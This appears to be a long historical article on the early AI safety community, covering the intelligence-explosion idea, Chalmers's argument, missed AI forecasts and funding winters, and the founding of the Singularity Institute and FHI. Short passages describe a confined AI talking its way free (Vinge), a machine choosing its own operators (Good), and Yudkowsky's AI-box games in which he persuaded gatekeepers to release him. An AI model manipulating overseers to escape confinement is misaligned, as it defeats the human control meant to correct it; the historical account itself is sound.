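# The AI Safety Community Around 2010 and Why Few Researchers Expected Superintelligence Soon

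## The idea of an intelligence explosion and the words used for it

The AI safety community is a loose group of researchers, writers and donors who work on the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe for humanity. Around 2010 the group was very small, and few members used that name. Most had ties to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit in California, or the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. They argued that within the century engineers might build machines more intelligent than any person, and that such machines could cause human extinction. Nearly all AI researchers ignored or rejected the argument.

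The community's core hypothesis was the intelligence explosion. If people build a machine that designs machines better than they can, that machine can design an even better one, and its successor can do the same, until machines far surpass human intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers carefully stated the hypothesis in *The Singularity* (2010). He remarked that academics had mostly left the subject to internet forums, popular books and the Singularity Institute's workshops, perhaps because it sounded so speculative.

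### From Butler to Vinge

The fear that machines might overtake people is older than the computer. Samuel Butler, an English writer who spent five years in New Zealand, read Darwin's *Origin of Species* there and wrote a letter titled "Darwin Among the Machines". *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, published it on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym Cellarius, as Taylor and Dorin recount. Butler argued that people were creating their own successors by improving machines a little every day, and would eventually become the inferior race. He proposed destroying every machine. The letter comes first in a history of such ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity* by lukeprog (2012), the online name of Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute.

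In Butler's letter, people still do most of the improving. Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer, went further in 1951. He described how machines might learn and improve, and concluded that they would "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Elsewhere that year, he wrote that even if people could keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", the species would feel greatly humbled (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

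Irving John Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, gave the full argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), published in the series *Advances in Computers*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

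Later writers usually stop quoting there, but the documentary maker James Barrat restores two points they leave out. Good's sentence adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and his paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat reads Good as hoping that better thinking would rescue people from the arms race and other dangers they could not manage alone. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. He also expected the step from human-level intelligence to far beyond it to be short. When the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden observed that it is easier to make human brains by the usual method, Good replied that if a machine could match a man at all, twice the money would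 probably buy ultraintelligence.

Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer, brought the idea to a larger public in 1993 with *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He adopted Good's mechanism and called the outcome the Singularity, the name by which most people knew it in 2010. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also doubted that anyone could keep such a mind confined, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would eventually give them helpful advice that also happened to set the prisoner free. Vinge counted the physical extinction of the human race among the possible results (Burden et al., 2023, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*).

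Neither Turing nor Good founded a field on this worry, most likely because nobody had a machine of the relevant kind to experiment on. Burden et al. note that these early writers also lacked a formal framework for making their speculations exact. Turing died in 1954. In 1970 Good called for an association to consider the matter, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He had already seen that switching off the power might fail, since a clever machine could recommend its own choice of operators. But for most of his life he seems to have regarded the machine mainly as a rescuer. Only in 1998 did he say that "survival" in the opening sentence of his article should probably read "extinction", in a biographical note that he wrote for an award ceremony but that nobody read aloud there. Chalmers adds that the article was little appreciated when it came out.

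### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers wanted opponents to be able to see exactly which step they had to deny. For the purposes of the argument he used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

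1. People will build AI before long.
2. Soon after AI exists, AI+ will exist.
3. Soon after AI+ exists, AI++ will exist.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long.

Each line of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest. The time words are meant loosely, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades.

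Chalmers offered two arguments that people will build AI. The first was that the brain is a machine, people will one day be able to simulate it closely, and a close enough simulation would behave as a person does. The second was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it too, and much faster. Philosophers had attacked such claims for decades. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose held that human thought can do things no algorithm can. Chalmers answered that an artificial system need not be an algorithm and could use whatever physical processes the brain uses. John Searle held that a simulated brain might understand nothing. Chalmers set this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a machine that merely acts superintelligent would change the world just as much. He conceded that every path to AI had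 so far "proved surprisingly difficult", and that the field's failed predictions should lower anyone's confidence.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people get to AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible. Copying brains is not extendible beyond a certain point either, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. A learning algorithm is extendible because its designers can improve it and train it for longer. Chalmers thought that if AI is possible, some extendible route to it probably exists. An opponent would have to hold that humans are at or near a limit, either of intelligence itself or of what they can create.

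The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's, and it carries most of the weight. Write *G* for intelligence, and suppose that people can build a system δ times as intelligent as themselves, with δ greater than 1. Suppose also that the ability to design intelligent systems grows at least in proportion to intelligence, an assumption that Chalmers named the proportionality thesis. Each generation is then at least δ times as intelligent as the one before:

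*G*ₙ₊₁ ≥ δ*G*ₙ, and so *G*ₙ ≥ δⁿ*G*₀.

With gains of 10% a generation (δ = 1.1), a hundredfold increase in intelligence takes 49 generations. But if the returns diminish, there may be no explosion. Chalmers imagined a gain of 10% that yields only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each generation of machines would be more intelligent than the last, without end, but none would be more than about 21% above the starting point.

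The argument therefore depends on the proportionality thesis, and the evidence for it was slight. Chalmers observed that a fairly small difference in ability between Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. That is suggestive, but it compares two humans in one field and doesn't show how the returns change far above the human range. Chalmers called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles.

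Chalmers treated the "speed explosion" as logically independent of the intelligence explosion, although the two would reinforce each other. The argument is that if computers double in speed every two years, and the engineers who achieve this are programs running on those computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the total time approaches four years. Physics rules out infinite speed, so the doublings must stop at some point.

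The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk and complained, in an article on the website of the technology think-tank IEET, that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The written version defines them, but only by comparison with human beings, and it assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale. Chalmers also gave a version for people who reject such a scale. It requires a specific ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and another ability that people care about and that rises with the first, such as scientific reasoning. He left open how closely such abilities go together in a machine.

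He thought that if the explosion didn't happen, the most likely reason would be that someone chose not to bring it about. He raised the possibility of a government ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. Their consensus was that the United States would not prevent such research, because a foreign power might then succeed first.

### Four separate claims

Chalmers concludes that superintelligence will exist. His premises don't imply that it will be dangerous or, if "before long" can mean centuries, that it will come soon. In the debates around 2010, people often failed to distinguish four claims: that machines of human-level intelligence or more are possible, that they will come soon, that they will then improve themselves very fast, and that they will be dangerous unless somebody takes great care to make them safe. Some writers did separate such claims. *The Singularity*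 (2012), an overview on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, treats the explosion, the unfriendliness of the resulting machines and the inevitability of the process as distinct theses, each with its own supporting arguments.

People disagreed about the individual claims. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's chief theorist, spent late 2008 debating whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, an event known in slang as "foom". Their posts make up most of a book by the two men. In a summary of its position, the Singularity Institute said it did not know when the explosion would occur, and it suspected that AI needed new insight into software more than faster chips. It did hold that the danger was real, because a machine indifferent to humans might put the scarce resources they need to other uses. The inventor Ray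 Kurzweil, by contrast, expected the singularity within decades and looked forward to it.

Chalmers accepted some of these claims without accepting all of them. He believed that human-level AI was possible, but said its arrival within thirty years would surprise him because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one-half. Once it arrived, he thought it not unreasonable to expect the later steps within years, and he took no position on whether the result would be good or bad. The philosopher Prinz (2013) concluded from the slow timetable in Chalmers's premises that superintelligence may be likely and still not come within the lifetime of anyone now alive. A researcher who told a reporter in 2010 that human-level AI was a century away had therefore answered only the claim about dates, not the other three.

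### The vocabulary of 2010

Narrow AI does one kind of task. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) gave the leading chess programs as examples. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine competent across many kinds of task, and a small research community adopted the term as its name in the 2000s. Human-level machine intelligence is a stricter notion that requires a machine to do virtually all human cognitive work, although surveys of experts have defined it in different ways, and the choice of definition can affect the answers. The term "superintelligence" was also in use. Bostrom, the director of the Oxford institute, had defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" (quoted in Burden et al.), which is a weaker requirement than Chalmers's comparison with a mouse.

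"Singularity" was the best-known word and the least exact. The mathematician John von Neumann had used it in the 1950s to describe technical progress so rapid that human affairs as people knew them could not continue. For Vinge, the essential feature was superhuman minds. Kurzweil's followers tended to mean accelerating technology in general, and a few people used the word strictly, for a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers used it only for Good's intelligence explosion. Someone who dismissed "the singularity" in 2010 might have meant any of these.

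The community usually called the goal of its work "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI whose goals are reliably good for people. Researchers now mostly speak of AI alignment, which is broader because a system can be aligned with the values of a single person or company. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. People in these circles knew the term from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). A timeline is a person's estimate of when human-level AI will arrive. The most useful timelines give a probability by a date, as Chalmers did when he put the chance before 2100 at over one-half.

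## Missed forecasts and funding collapses in AI research, 1956–2006

By 2010 people had been forecasting human-level machines for half a century, and nobody had built one. Some of the best-known forecasts were badly wrong, though few people had made them. AI researchers also remembered two "AI winters," when funding ran short after the field failed to deliver what it had promised. Many people concluded that anyone who still expected human-level AI within a few decades was repeating an old mistake. But the fact that past forecasts were too early doesn't by itself show that human-level AI was still far off.

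### The early forecasts

AI took its name from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Muehlhauser (2016), by then a researcher for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, read several histories of the field and traced many early forecasts to their original sources. He found two likely reasons for the founders' optimism. Some thought that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. Many also expected to learn within a few years how people think, and then to copy it.

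Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, made the most famous forecasts. In a 1957 talk, he said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as people do. He gave no date for that, but he made narrower forecasts for the next ten years: a computer would become world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. No computer beat a reigning world chess champion in a match until IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after Simon's 1967 deadline. According to *The optimists*, an unsigned online history, the music forecast came partly true, much later than Simon imagined, and it is debatable whether the theorem forecast has come true.

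Simon's other forecast was that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". It was first printed in 1960 and is usually quoted from a 1965 book, and it failed counting from either date. Muehlhauser points out that Simon went on to list work that people would keep, such as operating earth-moving equipment and jobs that need face-to-face contact, and he doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind. This context doesn't settle the question, because Simon was applying the economic doctrine of comparative advantage, under which people keep the jobs where the machines' lead is smallest, even if machines can do every job. He may have meant the technical claim exactly as he wrote it.

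In 1961, Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence within his lifetime. None had when he died in 2016. He was more confident in 1967, when he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. A generation later, in the 1990s, no program could understand an ordinary story or reliably name the objects in a room.

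In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach attributed an even bolder forecast to Minsky. He reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot he was describing, credited it with abilities it never had, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later recalled that he had shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy, who joked that hard work would produce an intelligent system in four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy saying anything like this before 1977, so what Minsky believed in 1970 remains uncertain.

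I. J. Good, who first described the intelligence explosion, guessed in 1962 that it would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected the ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

### The cuts of the 1970s

Some funders withdrew before these deadlines. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to, and the US government cancelled all its funding for machine translation. In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells, could not do certain things. Funding for neural network research soon fell to almost nothing. Congress also required DARPA, the US military's research agency, to fund work with a definite mission rather than basic research, and around 1973 the agency cut its spending on AI.

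In Britain the cuts followed a single report. The Science Research Council, which funded most university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and the group at Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer. According to McCarthy's review of the report, the council's head, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill to survey the field. Lighthill was a Cambridge expert on fluid dynamics who said he had no previous acquaintance with AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey early in 1973 with comments by four other scientists, and the volume became known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

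Lighthill distinguished three kinds of work: automation for specific purposes, such as machines that read printed characters; computer models of the brain and nervous system; and building general-purpose robots, which supporters justified as a bridge between the other two. He saw respectable progress in the first two, although it had often fallen short of expectations. Progress on robots had disappointed people even more. He argued that without that bridge, there was no unified field of AI for the council to support.

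Donald Michie, who directed the Edinburgh department, wrote an impassioned defence of its work, but his colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill. Historians still debate how independent the report was, because Lighthill was given quite a strong steer on what to find (Bushell, 2025, *Brain boxes*). Money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly, and the government ended its support in all but two universities. The academic establishment's loss of confidence lasted almost a decade, according to the overview in the online edition of Lighthill and colleagues. Britain made its next major attempt after a review meeting in September 1982.

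It is less clear whether this was a winter for the whole field. Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer who wrote a history of the subject, called the decade from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of useful applications kept total funding up while basic research struggled. Danny Hillis, who visited MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974, remembered explosive growth. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, methods that worked in simple demonstrations were failing on larger problems.

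### The expert-systems boom and its collapse

The applications that sustained funding were mostly expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists in a narrow field. The first commercial success was R1, which helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for new computers and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by 1988 and 500 more in development. In 1981 Japan announced its "Fifth Generation" project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. In response, American companies formed a research consortium and Britain restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

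Older researchers had seen similar optimism before. In 1982 Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune* magazine that he feared "romantic expectations" would again end in disappointment. In 1984 Minsky and Roger Schank, another senior researcher, complained that the new systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. The phrase "AI Winter" also began as a warning among researchers, near the height of the boom. Drew McDermott opened a panel discussion in 1984 by warning that one could come if researchers did not discipline themselves and educate the public.

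A second AI winter began in the late 1980s. Expert systems were costly to maintain because specialists had to keep revising the rules, and they failed on cases their builders had not foreseen. Many ran on special-purpose computers, and the market for these collapsed in 1987, once ordinary workstations could do the same work for less. Companies closed their AI groups, DARPA cut its spending again, and Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in the early 1990s without producing the intelligent computers its planners had described.

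Muehlhauser concluded that the excitement of the 1980s was mainly about profitable narrow programs, although people often cite this collapse as a second failure to deliver human-level AI. Even the 1982 *Fortune* article that quoted Winston opened with talk of genuine machine intelligence but went on to describe how hard it was to make simple programs work. The episode is therefore good evidence that AI companies and their backers overestimated a product, but much weaker evidence about when human-level AI will arrive, because few people in the boom were forecasting it.

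### The turn to narrow problems

Researchers had scientific reasons to give up on general intelligence. Techniques that solved simplified problems did not carry over to realistic ones, often because the number of possibilities a program had to search grew explosively with the size of the problem. Expert knowledge of one subject could reduce that search. Nilsson wrote that the field shifted its focus from general problem-solvers to expert programs in the 1970s, partly because building general systems was "very hard".

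Funding also pushed researchers towards narrow tasks. Lighthill had approved of automation with a definite purpose and condemned general-purpose robots, and DARPA had to tie the work it funded to a mission. A researcher who proposed to reduce the error rate of a speech recogniser could tell a funder what success would look like and when to check for it, but no comparable test existed for progress towards a general mind. In later decades, researchers in speech and vision increasingly competed on shared sets of test problems, which made progress on each task easy to measure.

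Grand claims about AI also hurt researchers' reputations, though the evidence for this is indirect. McDermott wrote in 1976 that AI had always been "on the border of respectability", and therefore close to crackpottery. Muehlhauser examined a collection of published forecasts and found only three between 1971 and 1992 that concerned anything like human-level AI. Two were by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one was by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated computer power. None of this shows that anyone lost a post or a grant for talking about human-level AI, but younger researchers who heard their seniors warn against grand claims had good reason to avoid them.

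The same pressures affected how researchers discussed the dangers of AI. In June 1972 ten men from AI research and related industries, including Michie, met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss threats to humanity from machines of human-level intelligence. They worried, among other things, that city dwellers might come to depend on computer networks that nobody could fully understand or control. They decided that it was too early to speculate about such effects. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a historical study of the meeting, calls that claim disingenuous and attributes it partly to threats to the researchers' funding.

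At a conference in 2006, fifty years after the Dartmouth workshop, McCarthy said the workshop had not met his expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

### Was the early optimism general?

Simon's and Minsky's forecasts are famous partly because they were so bold. Most early publications in the field contain no forecast at all, and Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason to write one. He did find one prominent doubter, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had taken part in the Dartmouth workshop but wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to win over John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, who admitted that he was no expert on computers. When Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day, properly programmed, could eventually read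 handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked whether he would live that long.

Another early critic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, argued in a 1965 paper that the AI techniques of the time could not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser expected the paper to be poor, but after reading it he thought Dreyfus was largely right, for roughly the right reasons. Few AI researchers responded to the paper, and those who did often misrepresented it.

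A poll from 1972 gives the best evidence of what a wider group believed. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported the views of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) included a table of what appear to be the same results. In it, 27% of respondents expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) counted 63 answers and took the median to be 50 years, or 2022. This was longer than the 30 to 40 years typical of surveys from 2005 onward. By 2010, only the forecasts of 20 years or less had been proved wrong.

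The poll has limits. Respondents seem to have had only five options, so anyone who expected a wait of 35 years may have had to round up to 50, and nobody asked how confident they were. Michie said little about the method, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a short page by a group that studies AI forecasts, notes that he may not have run the poll himself. By 1972 the US government had already abandoned machine translation and Lighthill was writing his survey, so the answers can't show what the same people would have said in 1960. They do show that AI researchers did not keep predicting, every year from Dartmouth onwards, that success was twenty years away.

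Michie also asked his respondents about the risk that intelligent machines might eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". The worry was therefore fairly common among computer scientists in 1972, nearly thirty years before anyone founded an organisation to work on it.

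Muehlhauser concluded that the optimism of 1956 to 1973 was real but that later writers commonly exaggerate it. After about 1973, few experts suggested that human-level AI might arrive in the medium term, and many had become cautious because of the earlier failures. Researchers trained in the 1980s or 1990s would have picked up this caution and known the embarrassing quotations from the earlier period.

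### Ninety-five predictions

The first systematic attempt to judge past AI forecasts came from the small community that worried about AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute reduced each of the 95 to a single year. Armstrong took the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the stated year if a forecaster gave it a 50% chance.

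The forecasts varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. About a third of the experts' predictions (21 of 62) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala found that the two groups' predictions looked almost identical, and that both resembled the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. They also found little support for a popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan fell within five years of its end.

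The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to rest on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. It had one for predictions that relied on "expert authority", which covered both experts who gave no reasons and other people who relied on experts. That column contained exactly 62 entries. Good, Kurzweil and Moravec had each been classed as both experts and non-experts, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, had apparently been counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was the likely explanation.

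Armstrong then counted the predictions again by type of forecaster. Among people who worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Mainstream AI researchers were therefore more cautious than AGI enthusiasts, so neither group's predictions should be used to represent the other's. Some clustering remained, but the groups were small and the 10-to-25-year window was wider than the original.

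The sample is also lopsided. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, added a few missing predictions, and ended with 65. Muehlhauser found that 46 of these came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and people whom one transhumanist interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The original collection had counted Michie's whole poll as a single prediction, and had accidentally done so twice. AI Impacts also found that survey respondents gave dates roughly a decade later than similar people who chose to make public statements, probably because people with exciting views are more eager to publish them.

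The cleaned data support part of the traditional story, that the founders who spoke in public were probably unusually optimistic. The median prediction in the whole set put human-level AI 30 years away, and six very early predictions all put it sooner. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only about 1.6% of the time.

### What a failed forecast implies

Armstrong and Sotala argued for much greater uncertainty about any date for human-level AI, but they did not conclude that it was far off. Experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. People who forecast human-level AI are guessing about a machine that nobody has built, and most get no feedback. If progress required only steady work and money, researchers might be able to estimate how long it would take, as managers do for other large projects.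 But it may require an idea that nobody has had yet, and researchers can't say whether that idea will take five years or a hundred. In a follow-up study of famous predictions, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) again found experts overconfident.

Until human-level AI exists, only forecasts that set the date too early can be proved wrong. A 1960 forecast that it would take 20 years had failed by 1980, but a forecast of 500 years could not have failed by 2010, however foolish it was. All 15 failed predictions in the dataset were therefore bound to be too early, whether or not forecasters in general lean towards optimism. This also weakens Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of failed and current predictions, since only predictions with fairly short deadlines had had time to fail.

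The years without success are some evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. Suppose that in 1960 someone thought it equally likely to arrive in any year of the next two centuries. The expected date would be 2060, and each decade would have a 5% chance. After fifty years without success, the expected date would be 2085, which is 25 years later. But the chance for the next decade would have risen to 6.7%, because the same total probability would now cover 15 decades instead of 20. Someone who also learned from those fifty years that the problem was much harder than it had looked should lower the chance for the next decade and move more of the probability to later dates. The size of that adjustment depends on an estimate of the remaining difficulty, which the failed forecasts don't provide.

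In a companion study of AI timelines, Muehlhauser (2016) wrote that he thought the evidence supported only a wide range. He was 70% confident that human-level AI would arrive between 10 and 120 years later, and he called even that estimate unstable.

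## The first organisations and their arguments, 2000–2008

The first organisation devoted to Good's idea came from outside AI research. Its founders knew one another from internet mailing lists for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to go beyond human biological limits. The most important was the extropians list, which started in 1991 and hosted long arguments about life extension, nanotechnology and AI. Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all posted to it. So did Anders Sandberg, who later worked with Bostrom at Oxford, and the investor Peter Thiel, who later gave money to Yudkowsky's institute. *Timeline of AI safety* treats 2000 to 2012 as a single period, when the first organisations appeared and kept close ties to transhumanism.

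Yudkowsky was the youngest of these people and had no academic training. He left school after the eighth grade because of poor health and taught himself computer science, according to a profile in the newspaper DT Next. In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's essay about the Singularity, and Yudkowsky was one of the 13 who did. He thought another commenter had underestimated how much an AI would differ from people. His response grew into "Coding a Transhuman AI", a long design sketch for a machine that could improve itself.

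In February 2000 a mailing list called SL4 opened for people who already took superintelligent machines seriously. The name was short for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised for how startling a future technology is. That May, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, he discussed starting an organisation with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins). The three founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, with the Atkinses providing its first funding. Its stated mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

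### From hastening AI to fearing it

The founders wanted a friendly superintelligence soon. Many transhumanists expected nanotechnology to become dangerous, and the worst case they imagined was "grey goo", tiny robots that copy themselves until they consume everything. A friendly superintelligence might prevent this if it came first. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* traces versions of this argument to Bostrom, Kurzweil and Goertzel. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that superintelligence was especially worth promoting because it could reduce many other threats, although it had dangers of its own.

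Yudkowsky also had a philosophical reason to hurry. He thought that if moral truths exist, a superintelligence would probably discover and act on them, and that if they don't, a world in which an AI kills everyone is no worse than any other. Building one therefore seemed safe to try in either case. Making people more intelligent was another route to the same end, and in December 2002 he wrote that he would gladly help anyone who would spend at least $100 million a year on it. Nobody was offering that money, and computers kept getting faster, so the institute worked on AI.

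In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky described the goals and architecture that a benevolent AI would need, and analysed how its psychology might differ from a human's. The AI's main goal would be to become friendlier, and it would use experience to correct its idea of friendliness. Yudkowsky still regarded this work as a precaution, because he wasn't yet sure that an unfriendly superintelligence was possible. He argued that a designer who didn't know whether one design was friendly should choose another that was.

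In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) described how he changed his mind. While writing a science-fiction story about a device that forces a chosen outcome to happen without thinking, he looked for what it had in common with human intelligence and natural selection, which also produce unlikely results. He called each an optimisation process, one that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". Such a process can steer towards any outcome, depending on what its designers put into it, and nothing in it checks whether the outcome is good. When he re-examined an AI design he had made in 1997, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and converted everything in reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

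The date of this change rests on memory, and Yudkowsky admitted in that essay that he wasn't sure of the order of events or even the year. A reader commented that it had mostly happened about a year earlier than he said. Five days later, in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) placed the realisation about his old design in late 2002.

Burden et al. write that the institute moved at some point from trying to speed up advanced AI to dealing with its dangers, but that the date is unclear. The institute kept its original mission until 2007, when it adopted one about "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence". Most likely, Yudkowsky's views changed around 2002 and the institute followed over several years. Even after the change, it hoped to build advanced AI itself, once it knew how to do so safely.

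Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, objected to that plan in the comments on Yudkowsky's second essay. He expected that making an AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one. A group that insisted on solving friendliness first would therefore probably finish second, and its work would make no difference. He also thought that people who studied friendliness without a concrete design would miss important things. Yudkowsky replied that friendliness couldn't be added later, because it ruled out most ways of building the machine. He also said he had noticed that each AI builder justified going ahead by the risk that someone else would build one first. Neither reply answers Legg's point about timing, because if careless builders are faster, the careful group's work helps only if the careless ones adopt it.

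### Silicon Valley and the Singularity Summits

For its first few years the institute mainly supported Yudkowsky's research. In 2002 he twice played an AI locked in a computer and tried to persuade a volunteer "gatekeeper", by conversation alone, to let him out. Both gatekeepers released him. He kept the conversations secret, so nobody else could judge how he had done it, and two volunteers from his own circle are weak evidence of how a trained guard would behave. But the exercise made Vinge's old worry about confinement more vivid.

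The institute became more visible after it hired Tyler Emerson as executive director in 2004. In February 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, close to the technology investors who could fund its work. The following winter Thiel matched other people's donations up to $100,000, and he joined its board of advisers in February 2006.

In May 2006 the institute helped to hold the first Singularity Summit, a one-day meeting at Stanford University. Kurzweil, Bostrom and Yudkowsky spoke, as did Bill McKibben, an environmental writer who opposed the technologies they discussed. The *San Francisco Chronicle* called the event a "coming-out party" for transhumanism. Later summits took place in San Francisco in 2007, San Jose in 2008 and New York in 2009. Through them the institute reached scientists and business people who were unlikely to join a mailing list, but the summits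 also tied its warnings about AI to Kurzweil's much more optimistic forecasts.

### An institute at Oxford

Bostrom took a more academic route. He had joined the extropians list in 1995 and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to give transhumanism more respectable standards of argument. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, initially for three years. James Martin, a wealthy writer on technology, paid for it through a new Oxford school he had endowed. Sandberg (2024), a long-serving member of the institute, writes in its history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, that Martin's role "cannot be overstated", because ordinary academic funders preferred established topics that clearly belonged to one discipline. Martin thought that in the twenty-first century humanity would either secure its future or ruin it, and he argued for the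 institute whenever he visited Oxford.

FHI's first large project was on human enhancement, although later accounts often describe the institute as focused on AI risk. The European Union funded the project, ENHANCE, which studied the ethics of enhancement from 2006 to 2008. The Oxford researchers worked on drugs and other methods for improving thought. They shared offices with the Uehiro Centre, a practical ethics group. Sandberg recalls that the small staff felt strong pressure to write papers other academics would recognise, and sometimes worked on less relevant subjects to pay the bills. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and 5 books.

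FHI gradually came to focus on technologies that could change the human condition, risks that could end humanity, and methods for thinking about such uncertain subjects. In 2007 it held a workshop on whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. Sandberg and Bostrom published a technical plan for it in 2008.

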